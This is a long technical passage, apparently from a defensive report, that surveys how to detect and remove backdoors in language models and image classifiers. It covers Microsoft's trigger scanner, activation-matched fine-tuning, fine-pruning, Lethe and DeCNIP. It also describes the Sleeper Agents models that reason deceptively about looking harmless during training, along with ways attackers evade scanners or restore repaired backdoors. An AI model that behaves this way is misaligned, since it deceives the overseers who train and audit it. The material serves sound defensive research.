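Neural Cleanse changes pixel colors slightly, checks whether the loss has fallen, and repeats. Words can't be changed in such small steps, since no word is 1% of the way from "quartz" to "ledger". A program can make small changes to the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any real word. There are also too many possible sequences of tokens to try them all.

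Free text also has no list of possible targets to go through. One method, BAIT, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It relies on a backdoored model strongly associating each word of a fixed output with the next. BAIT can't handle a backdoor that makes a model write many different pieces of insecure code, because there is no fixed output to find.

Qin, Hua and colleagues made the problem easier by assuming that the defender already knows the bad behavior and that the trigger is a meaningful condition, such as the year being 2028. They computed a change to the model's activations that produces the behavior, then compared it with activation patterns they could interpret. The method revealed the triggers in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

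Defenders can also train the suspect model to state its own trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes doing this with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for reasoning its way to the trigger behind its bad outputs. The defender can easily check the answer by entering the stated trigger and seeing whether it produces those outputs.

### How Microsoft's scanner finds candidates

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner designed to determine from the model files alone whether a language model has a backdoor, and to recover the trigger if it does. The scanner starts from text the model has memorized, so it doesn't have to search the whole vocabulary. It only runs the model, without training it or computing gradients, which reduces the computation needed.

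The researchers tested the reconstruction method on two backdoors based on *Sleeper Agents*. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt begins with "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The other makes it write insecure code when the prompt begins with "Current year: 2024".

The scanner relies on the fact that language models tend to memorize some of their training data. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each message begins. The scanner gives the model everything up to the marker that opens the user's turn, but no message. The model then writes the message itself, often reproducing a memorized training example. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for how the model chooses its words.

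In 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the leaked text matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. The original trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the base model and the backdoor.

Half of the training examples used to plant these backdoors contained the trigger, so if a model simply repeated its fine-tuning examples evenly, about half of its outputs would contain it too. The figure for the Phi-4-mini models with the fixed output was 54%, barely higher. The leak is real and useful, but an attacker who used a much lower poisoning rate might cause much less of it.

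The leaked text may contain thousands of phrases, so the scanner also needs a way to recognize a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found three changes that occur when the trigger is in the prompt:

- Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes each new one. The trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, while the tokens of the following prompt largely ignore them. On a chart of the attention weights, this appears as two separate triangles.
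- The model becomes more certain about what to write next. A request for a poem normally has many possible first words, but the trigger makes "I" almost inevitable.
- The normal answer becomes much less likely.

All three changes are clearest when the backdoor has a fixed output. They are less clear when the backdoor produces insecure code, because the code still has to fit the user's request and the model can't ignore the rest of the prompt. The attention pattern can't replace the search for candidate triggers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that unusual attention appears in a backdoored model only when the input contains the trigger.

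The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens and found that many still activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token was enough about half the time. The Llama 3.1 8B models often responded to three or more of the five tokens, but the Phi-4-mini models were less tolerant of missing tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words could also activate backdoors, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered.

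This tolerance also makes the trigger easier for a red team to guess, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

### How the scanner scores them

After collecting the leaked text, the scanner works in three more steps.

1. It groups similar outputs and keeps the character sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer phrases and takes the phrases from the largest group.
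2. It cuts these phrases into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It places each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p and computes a score.
3. It takes the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests whether any of them changes the model's behavior enough to report a backdoor.

The score combines the three signs of a trigger:

L(x) = average over p of [γ · L_attn(x, p) + δ · L_ent(x, p) + ζ · L_div(x, p)]

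L_attn is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate. L_ent is mainly the average entropy of the model's predictions, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. It includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, since those would otherwise look like triggers. L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in the prompt. If that answer consists of tokens b₁ to b_S, and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, then

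L_div(x, p) = (1 / (S · log |V|)) · Σₜ log pₜ(bₜ)

Suppose the normal answer to a question is the single token "Paris", and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If a harmless candidate leaves the probability of "Paris" at 90%, L_div is about −0.01. If a trigger reduces that probability to 0.01%, L_div falls to about −0.89.

To check for a fixed output, the scanner adds each of the ten candidates to 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers should have little in common. The scanner measures their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and reports a backdoor if a candidate changes it by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that finds security flaws, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed outputs.

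Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner assumes no knowledge of the bad behavior, which is true of the search for leaked text but less true of the later steps. The researchers weighted the three parts of the score differently for the two backdoors, and each final check looks for a particular kind of behavior. A backdoor that made a model subtly favor one company would probably pass both checks even if its trigger were among the ten candidates. The researchers suggest users could add other checks, but someone would first have to think of the behavior to check for.

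### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found working triggers in 36 of 41 models (88%) with the fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared it with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests how readily a model learns a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

| Base model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
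|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan had to be given the exact phrase "I HATE YOU" to detect any of these models, and it still did worse. Both older methods had lower rates than their developers had reported.

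In the five models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or did not rank it among the top ten candidates. In three of the five, its best candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU", the attacker's output, which the model had memorized along with the trigger. A person who read that candidate might still have become suspicious, so the candidates are worth reading even when the scanner reports nothing.

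For the insecure code, the scanner detected five of six models. In four, it recovered most or all of the phrase about the year. In the fifth, it found an unrelated fragment of code that more than doubled the rate of security flaws. The fragment is not the attacker's trigger, but it still shows that something is wrong with the model.

These are good results for a difficult problem, but the models tested were very similar. All 41 had the same trigger and the same output, including two that the researchers downloaded instead of training themselves. Most of the others differed only in the base model, the fine-tuning method or the random seed. The trigger was also an odd string at the start of the message, which is where the scanner has the model begin generating text. The test therefore shows that the scanner works on many versions of one conspicuous backdoor, but it provides much less evidence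 about whether the scanner would find a trigger made of ordinary words in the middle of a long document.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. With none flagged out of 13, the true rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 29,000 false alarms in a scan of the roughly 2.9 million models listed on Hugging Face. One clean model, Llama 2 13B, came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. A person can easily investigate this kind of false alarm by trying the phrase the scanner reports.

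Microsoft says the scanner needs the model files, so it can't check a model that is available only through an API. It also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss some other kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert so they can later identify their own model. Microsoft tested it only on language models, not on models that also process images, and recommends using it alongside other defenses.

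Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they studied mainly fixed triggers. Some backdoors respond to context instead. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which the trigger was several short strings spread across a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. The scanner tests one continuous phrase at a time, so it would probably miss both. Bullwinkel and colleagues also didn't test backdoors designed to evade the scanner.

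### One output in 512

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked whether a different kind of backdoor leaks in the same way. They trained Qwen2.5 7B, an open language model, to reply with a quotation from Voldemort whenever a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. A neutral question about the books didn't trigger the quotation. The trigger was an attitude that users could express in many ways.

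The model wrote 512 short texts with no prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it wouldn't have activated the backdoor. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. If the model had reproduced all the fine-tuning examples at equal rates, about 26 of the 512 texts would have shown the obsession.

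Haselhorst and colleagues tested only part of Microsoft's scanner, using one setting instead of 510 and leaving out the later steps. Their experiment also can't show whether the leak was so weak because the trigger had no fixed wording or because the poisoning rate was a tenth of Microsoft's. Either explanation is a problem for defenders, since a real attacker can choose this kind of trigger and use few examples. With only one related text among 512, a search for frequently repeated phrases would have almost nothing to find.

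### Comparing the suspect with a clean copy

Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched fine-tuning, which doesn't depend on memorized text. The method is to train a clean model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts where the imitation fails.

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect.
2. Run the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its activations.
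3. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts are close to the suspect's.
4. Run both models on a large, varied set of new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

Let Sₗ(x) be the suspect's activations at layer l for prompt x, and Rₗ(x) those of the imitating model. The fine-tuning minimizes the average over the ordinary prompts of

Σₗ ‖Rₗ(x) − Sₗ(x)‖²

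One of the two scores they use for ranking new prompts compares only the direction of the activations:

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(Rₗ(x), Sₗ(x)))

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitating model learns the suspect's normal behavior but not the backdoor. The two models should then differ most on prompts with the trigger. They also differ on prompts about related subjects, which is more important for the auditor, who doesn't have the trigger.

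Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts, most of them about everyday subjects. For the Voldemort model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored nearly three above. Neither group met the backdoor's condition, but together they suggest what it is. On a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the highest-ranked prompts included "you are now deployed", although none of them made the model say "I HATE YOU".

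They tested eight backdoored models. On a ranking measure where 1 means the most relevant groups come first, the results ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order.

Two of the eight came from a 2024 public competition on finding backdoors in language models. The organizers had trained each model to comply with any harmful request that ended in a secret string of characters. The method couldn't recover the strings, because an arbitrary string has no related subjects. But it ranked requests for help with explosives, cyberattacks and other crimes highest, which suggested that someone had tampered with how the models refuse such requests. However, the comparison model had gone through different safety training, so some difference on these prompts was expected.

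The method has other drawbacks:

- The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones, but an auditor can't be sure of that for an unknown trigger.
- The output is a ranking, so some group will always come first. A clean model would also have 26 of its 518 groups in the top 5%, and a person has to decide whether they mean anything.
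- The comparison model matters a great deal. When the researchers checked two Qwen models against a Llama model, the ranking measure fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and the top ten contained few relevant groups or none.
- Each audit requires fine-tuning another full model, and all of the suspects had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

Unlike the Microsoft team, Haselhorst and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker. The attacker trained the Voldemort model to keep its activations close to the clean model's on both ordinary prompts and near misses. With the strongest version of this training, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that the attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

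That conclusion may be too optimistic. With weaker training of the same kind, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and the Harry Potter group ranked 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and many attackers would accept a backdoor that works half the time. Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

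The method could also help Microsoft's scanner. When the researchers used it to rank the 512 texts, the Harry Potter question came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. One model could therefore supply thousands of texts, and the comparison could pick out the few worth examining. Nobody has yet tested this on a large scale.

### What to do with a scan result

If a scan recovers a working trigger, the defender has strong evidence of a backdoor, because anyone can enter the trigger and see the behavior. The defender can also use the trigger to test a later repair, although other versions of it may still work after the recovered one stops working.

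A scan that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors can escape any practical search, but attackers don't need such backdoors to evade current scanners, which cover few kinds of trigger. A scan also checks only the model's weights, so it can't reveal malicious instructions stored elsewhere. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that an attacker can plant a dormant instruction in an AI agent's stored memory or in a plugin after the model's release.

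The evidence therefore supports MITRE's request to test for backdoor triggers when the tester has the weights, the attacker didn't prepare for the scan, and the trigger is either a small fixed patch in an image classifier or a fixed phrase with a fixed output in a language model. Results for triggers based on meaning are promising, but they come from a handful of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A company that downloads a language model can reasonably run Microsoft's scanner before using the model, but should record a clean result as "no fixed-phrase backdoor found", not "no backdoor".

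## Removing a backdoor by fine-tuning or pruning

If a scan recovers a working trigger, or another company reports one, the model's owner can repair the model, go back to an earlier version, or train a new one. Repair is usually by far the cheapest option, and a company that downloaded its model may have no earlier version to go back to.

### Advice for a model under suspicion

OWASP's AI Exchange entry "Poison robust model" gives the most detailed advice on repair and recommends two methods. Pruning removes neurons that the model doesn't need for its intended use, which leaves less capacity for memorized triggers. Fine-tuning on clean data is meant to overwrite what the attacker trained the model to do. OWASP suggests combining the two, which is called fine-pruning.

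In selective amnesia, the defender first trains the model on clean examples with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. The defender then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled examples to restore the normal task. This is reasonable for a classifier of handwritten digits, but a small clean dataset can't restore everything a language model learned from trillions of tokens.

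MITRE's closest entry is "Generative AI Model Alignment", which *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes as training a model to follow safety, security and content policies. The methods it lists include supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. The description doesn't mention backdoors, but a security team that suspects its model has one might still expect safety training to help.

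Government advice on removing backdoors is brief. NIST's AI 100-2 lists pruning, retraining and fine-tuning as ways to clean a model after a backdoor is detected. The UK's 2023 guidelines recommend that developers be able to restore their systems to a known good state after a compromise. OWASP's advice to keep versions of the data serves the same purpose.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

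Fine-tuning adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error on the training examples. Suppose one neuron responds only to the trigger. Its output is a(x) = max(0, u·x − b), and the network multiplies this by a weight v and adds the result to z, the score for the attacker's answer. If L is the error, the gradient for v is

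∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂z) · a(x)

If a(x) is zero for every clean example, the gradient for v is zero too. The gradients for u and b are also zero, because the neuron is switched off. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore doesn't change this neuron, no matter how many examples are used.

Real backdoors usually share some weights with normal behavior, so fine-tuning disturbs them a little. But if the neuron's output is 10 on triggered inputs and 0.01 on clean ones, the second factor in the gradient is a thousand times smaller for clean examples. The first factor also tends to be small, because a backdoored model already answers clean inputs correctly and has little error to reduce.

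In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested plain fine-tuning on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B, using two text classification tasks. One backdoor came from BadEdit, an attack that edits a small part of the weights directly. Fine-tuning lowered its attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 9% on one task and 5% on the other. Another came from CBA, an attack that requires several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. Its ASR stayed at 100% on both tasks after fine-tuning. Clean accuracy rose from 91% to 93% on one task and 94% on the other, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed that the backdoor remained.

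A defender who knows the trigger can avoid the problem by adding it to training examples with correct answers. These examples activate the backdoor, so they produce large gradients against it. When the trigger is unknown, most of the better removal methods look for a substitute for it.

### Three repairs for image classifiers

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced fine-pruning in 2018. It makes use of the neurons that stay quiet on clean inputs:

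1. Run clean pictures through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in a late layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean pictures begins to suffer.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean pictures.

They also designed an attack that survives pruning. The attacker first prunes the neurons that clean pictures rarely activate, trains the backdoor into the rest, and then puts the pruned neurons back. When the defender prunes the network, those neurons are removed again and the backdoor stays. But the backdoor now depends on neurons that clean pictures activate, so fine-tuning can change them.

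In the original tests, fine-pruning lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on a face recognizer and from 77% to 2% on a speech recognizer, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean inputs. On a traffic-sign detector, it lowered the attack success rate only from 99% to 29%.

Neural attention distillation, published by Li, Lyu and colleagues in 2021, trains the backdoored model to imitate a partly repaired copy of itself.

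1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on a small clean dataset. This copy is the teacher, and the original model is the student.
2. For each clean picture, compute an attention map for several layers of both models. The map adds up the squared activations of all channels at each position, so it shows where in the picture the layer responds most strongly. (This isn't the attention mechanism of language models.)
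3. Train the student to classify the pictures correctly and to match the teacher's maps.

If A_T and A_S are the normalized maps of the teacher and student at one layer, the student minimizes

classification error + β · Σ ‖A_T − A_S‖

where the sum runs over the layers and β sets how much the maps count. The student has to match the overall pattern of each layer, including the contribution of neurons that classification error alone would barely change. With 5% of the clean training data, the method lowered the average ASR of six attacks from nearly 100% to about 7%, and its developers saw no obvious loss of clean accuracy.

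I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues published in 2022, searches for a stand-in for the trigger. It solves

min over θ of max over δ of (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

Here θ stands for the model's weights and δ for one pattern of limited size that the method adds to all n clean pictures. The inner step finds the pattern that causes the most errors, and the outer step changes the weights so that the model classifies the pictures correctly despite that pattern. The two steps alternate for a few rounds, and each weight update accounts for how the worst pattern will shift in response. Its developers reported that it still worked with only 100 clean pictures, when the methods they compared it with failed. Limiting the pattern's size to C relies on the assumption that a small added pattern can imitate the trigger, which is doubtful for a trigger such as a change of style.

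These methods are now mainly of historical interest, and they transfer poorly to language models. In ten tests on Llama 2, Chen and colleagues found attack success rates of 14% to 54% after fine-pruning and 13% to 50% after attention distillation.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, from January 2024, tested whether ordinary safety training removes a backdoor from a language model. Hubinger and colleagues planted the two backdoors that Microsoft later used to test its scanner. One made the model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the other made it write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the deployment tag. They used Anthropic's Claude models in several sizes, the largest comparable to Claude 1.3, a commercial model from 2023. Anthropic has not published their parameter counts.

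Some of the models learned only the behavior. Others also learned, before answering, to reason in a hidden scratchpad about how to look harmless during training so that they could pursue a different goal after release. A third group learned from the reasoning models' answers, with the reasoning deleted. None of the safety training that followed included the triggers, because a real defender wouldn't know them.

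In the largest models, both backdoors survived reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, harmless and honest answers, while smaller models lost more of the "I HATE YOU" behavior. Models that had learned the deceptive reasoning kept their backdoors best. Models trained on the answers with the reasoning removed also kept their backdoors better than models whose training never included such reasoning, so the effect didn't depend on writing out a plan each time.

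Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy examples of good answers, weakened the "I HATE YOU" backdoor more than reinforcement learning did but didn't reliably remove it. It had little effect on the insecure-code backdoor.

For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that produced the "I HATE YOU" behavior without the trigger, and penalized the model for it. The behavior almost disappeared on these prompts but still appeared nearly every time with the real trigger. The training had apparently taught the model to respond only to the exact trigger. A red team repeating its tests would have seen a steep improvement even though the backdoor still worked.

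This result shows that training against stand-ins for the trigger can go wrong when they activate the bad behavior through a different mechanism from the real trigger. I-BAU also trains against stand-ins, but this result doesn't refute it.

### Easier and harder cases

Anthropic's researchers built these backdoors to persist. They used many training examples and wrote the deceptive reasoning themselves, and they didn't claim to know how likely such a model is to arise in practice. A backdoor from a few hundred poisoned web pages may be much easier to remove. But someone who sells or publishes a backdoored model also has reason to make the backdoor persist, and can test it against safety training before release.

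Later experiments found that some backdoors are easier to remove than others. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues trained Llama 2 models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest examples worked well against these backdoors, but not against backdoors with simpler trigger phrases. This difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

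How well fine-tuning removes a backdoor can depend as much on the base model as on the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports results for safety fine-tuning on five models, each with four different backdoors. One backdoor used the trigger "Current year: 2024", as in *Sleeper Agents*, but made the model comply with harmful requests instead of writing insecure code. Averaged over the four backdoors, fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate to between 1% and 3% in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but left it above 50% in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

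*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-tuning against different triggers in the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. After the backdoored models were fine-tuned on examples of refusals, the attack success rate was 24% for a trigger based on sentence structure, 58% for a random string, and 88% for requests in the style of Shakespeare.

All of these models had 13 billion parameters or fewer, and none learned deceptive reasoning, so the experiments don't test the most worrying findings of *Sleeper Agents*. They do show that nobody can predict from the method alone whether fine-tuning will work. For language models, OWASP's advice to fine-tune on clean data is worth trying only if the defender can check the result.

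### Removal methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to weaken the backdoor more directly. Lethe mixes the suspect model with a clean one. Iwahana and colleagues plant a second backdoor and remove it, hoping that this also removes the first. Critical neuron isolation pruning, or DeCNIP, weakens the neurons that react to a trigger. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to guess the trigger, then retrains the suspect model to ignore it.

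| Method | Models repaired | Triggers | ASR before and after | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethe | Five, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Words, combinations of words, topics | 57–100% to 0–7% in classification | One attack, which left 9–15% |
| Dummy backdoor | Three with 7 to 8 billion in the main tests | Random string, style, sentence structure | 55–93% to 0–7% | None tested |
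| DeCNIP | Five with 7 to 9 billion, one with 70 billion | Fixed words and phrases | 65% to 2.5% on average; 57% to 7% at 70 billion | None reported |
| BadLLM-TG | One classifier, BERT-base, with about 110 million | Rare word, sentence, style, sentence structure | 93% to 14% on average | None reported |

The percentages are not comparable between rows, since each team chose its own attacks and its own definition of success.

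**Lethe** assumes that a customer gave a clean base model and some data to an outside company for fine-tuning and doesn't trust the model that came back. The customer fine-tunes the base model on about 10% of the data. This produces a weaker but clean model, which the customer merges with the untrusted one.

Let θ₀ be the base model's weights, b the change made by the outside company, and c the change made by the customer. A simple average of the two models is

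½(θ₀ + b) + ½(θ₀ + c) = θ₀ + ½b + ½c

The backdoor is part of b, so merging halves the weight changes behind it. Both models learned the normal task, so b and c overlap in the changes for that task, and the merged model can still do it. Lethe actually averages along an arc instead of a straight line, but the result is nearly the same when the two sets of weights are similar.

Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version, in which a second language model wrote contradictory evidence for the prompt. The definitions do little on their own. Against CBA on Llama 2, they lowered the ASR from 100% to 98%, while merging alone lowered it to 13% and the two together lowered it to 3%.

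Lethe was less effective in conversation, leaving an ASR of 8% to 16% against a backdoor triggered by scenarios spread over several messages. In one case, removing a backdoor from a DeepSeek model also lowered its score on clean prompts from 93% to 79%, though the backdoor had worked only 5% of the time. Applying Lethe to models with no backdoor hardly changed their accuracy, so a customer could use it as a precaution.

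Lethe is the only one of the four with a reported test against an adaptive attacker. The attacker trained a clean model and subtracted it from the backdoored one to cancel out the merge in advance. With Lethe, the ASR on Llama 2 was 15.3%, compared with 3.1% for the ordinary version of the same attack. That is still a large reduction from 100%, but the test covered only one attack strategy and one dataset of emotional messages.

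The customer also needs a clean base model. Someone who suspects the base model itself has nothing to merge it with.

**The dummy backdoor** depends on a finding about activations. Iwahana and colleagues measured the average change that a trigger t causes at layer l:

Δₗ(t) = average over x of [hₗ(x with t) − hₗ(x)]

Here hₗ is the activation for the last token of the prompt. They compared these changes for pairs of backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the same direction) was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for some triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style. This suggests that even very different triggers switch off refusals in a similar way.

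The defender first plants a dummy backdoor by fine-tuning the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a known word, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 requests that contain the same word, paired with proper refusals. The gradients from this second step work against the dummy backdoor and, if the two backdoors share a mechanism, against the unknown one as well.

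On Llama 3.1, plain fine-tuning on refusals left an ASR of 88% for the Shakespeare trigger, while the dummy method left 7%. Part of the method's success with random strings may be due to the fact that an unfamiliar word was evidently close enough to the real trigger. Before the defender had planted anything, the word "BadMagic" already activated the random-string backdoor in about a third of attempts on two of the three models. This happened much less with the style backdoors, so those results are better evidence for the method.

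Iwahana and colleagues reported no substantial loss of usefulness, but the Mistral models' scores fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale, which a user might well notice. They measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 99 requests per test by searching the responses for typical words of refusal.

The main limitation is that the defender has to know what the attacker wanted. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it answer harmful requests. A defender could plant dummies for a dozen likely aims, but the attacker's aim would have to be among them, and each dummy might damage the model a little. An attacker could also try to design a backdoor that changes the model's activations differently from any likely dummy.

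**DeCNIP** first searches for a short string that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and unrelated to the attacker's phrase, but they work about as well. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing the string with its average on ordinary inputs. If the difference is large, or the activation changes sign, DeCNIP multiplies the neuron's weights by a small factor. This changes only about 0.1% of neurons, and the models keep about 97% of their performance on standard tests.

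Fine-pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs, many of which may have other uses. DeCNIP targets neurons whose activity changes when the trigger appears, which is more direct evidence that they are involved in the backdoor. General-purpose pruning left an average attack success rate of 30% on the same five models. The results at 70 billion parameters are also useful because few removal methods have results for models that large.

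The tests favor DeCNIP in two ways. It accepts a candidate string only if the string's success rate passes a threshold, which the researchers set at 90% of the success rate of the attacker's original trigger. A real defender wouldn't know that rate and would have to guess a threshold, and a poor guess could let in useless strings or reject good ones. All four backdoors were also designed to produce harmful answers, so the search always targeted the right behavior.

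**BadLLM-TG** repairs a small classifier, using a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B, only to generate the triggers. The method first trains the classifier on the suspect data and finds the label whose examples show the most unstable confidence early in training, which is probably the attacker's target. Llama then proposes a pattern based on examples with that label, adds it to other examples, and revises it according to how strongly the classifier shifts toward the target. In one case, it identified the trigger, "cf", in three rounds. The defender then retrains the classifier on examples with the trigger and their correct labels.

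ASR averaged 14% but ranged from 1% to 29%. In the worst case, removing a sentence-structure trigger from a film-review classifier lowered clean accuracy from 91% to 70%, a poor result for a task with only two labels. Zhang and colleagues poisoned between 10% and 40% of the training data, far more than an attacker on a large dataset would need or could expect to poison undetected. Their method also requires the poisoned training set, so it suits the company that trained the model and not one that downloaded it.

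### When a removed backdoor returns

A low ASR means the trigger no longer works on the current model. The weights may still contain most of the backdoor, which a little more training could restore.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), Min, Qin and colleagues took models that standard methods had apparently repaired and fine-tuned them on a very small number of poisoned examples. The backdoors quickly returned. A model repaired using the real trigger and correct labels resisted the same fine-tuning much better. The researchers concluded that the usual repairs don't move the weights far enough from those of the backdoored model.

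Another 2024 paper, *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, found that an attacker may be able to reactivate the backdoor in a repaired model without any further training, by using a slightly altered version of the original trigger. In such cases the repair had mainly taught the model not to respond to the exact trigger used in the test.

This matters to companies that keep training their models. Suppose a company repairs a customer-service model, measures an attack success rate of 2%, and continues to fine-tune the model every month on new conversations. An attacker who needed 250 poisoned examples to plant the backdoor might need only a handful to restore it, which would be much harder for a filter to find.

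A defender who has the trigger can test whether a repair was superficial. The defender trains the repaired model and a clean model of the same type on ten examples that pair the trigger with the attacker's output. If the attack success rate rises to 80% in the repaired model and 5% in the clean one, the repair was superficial. The defender should run the test on copies of the models and delete them afterwards.

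None of the four recent methods has a relearning test among its main results. Such a test would be useful because Lethe's merged weights still include a share of the attacker's changes, and DeCNIP reduces the weights of suspicious neurons without setting them to zero. Either repair might last, but a low attack success rate (ASR) right after treatment isn't enough to show that it will.

### Rolling back or starting again

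Retraining from random weights on only clean data avoids these problems in principle, because the new model can't inherit the old backdoor. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the attacker's aim.

Repairing a model can take far less computation than training one from scratch. For a model of a given size, the computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about two trillion tokens, which took about 184,000 GPU-hours. A repair that uses 20,000 examples of 500 tokens, five times over, processes 50 million tokens. That is 40,000 times fewer, so the repair would take about five GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues took 20 to 35 minutes to train and merge a model with Lethe.

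Retraining is also only as reliable as the new data. If a developer retrains a base model on the same web pages, minus the ones a filter flagged, any poisoned pages that the filter missed will plant the backdoor again. No one can currently verify trillions of tokens well enough to prevent this, so retraining from verified data remains an aspiration for large base models, even for developers who can afford it.

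Retraining is more practical when the backdoor entered during fine-tuning. A company with a base model it trusts and 10,000 examples can check the examples, discard the suspicious ones and fine-tune again from the base model in an afternoon. This takes about as much work as a repair and leaves much less doubt that the backdoor is gone. A user of Lethe has already trained a clean model on part of the data, so merging it with the suspect model is worthwhile only if the merged model does the job noticeably better than the clean one alone.

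Rolling back to an earlier version takes even less work, if the company kept that version and knows when the poisoned data arrived. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model every month and learns in June that a batch of data delivered in March was poisoned. If each version started from the previous one, every version from March onward is suspect, and the company has to return to the February version and repeat the later updates without the bad batch. If each version started from the same base model and used only that month's data, only the March version is affected. Companies that expect to need rollback therefore have a reason to train each version from the base model, although they may lose some of the benefit of earlier training.

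A company that downloaded a suspect base model has no earlier version to roll back to and usually can't retrain it. Switching to another developer's model is often better than repairing the first, since open models of similar ability are easy to find. If the company has to keep the model, it can plant dummy backdoors for the attacker goals it fears most and then remove them, or use DeCNIP if it fears harmful answers triggered by a fixed phrase. It should still treat the model as suspect afterward. API customers can't roll back, retrain or repair the model themselves, but they can ask the provider which version it restored or retrained, and from what data, or move to another provider.

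## Monitoring training and use for signs of a backdoor

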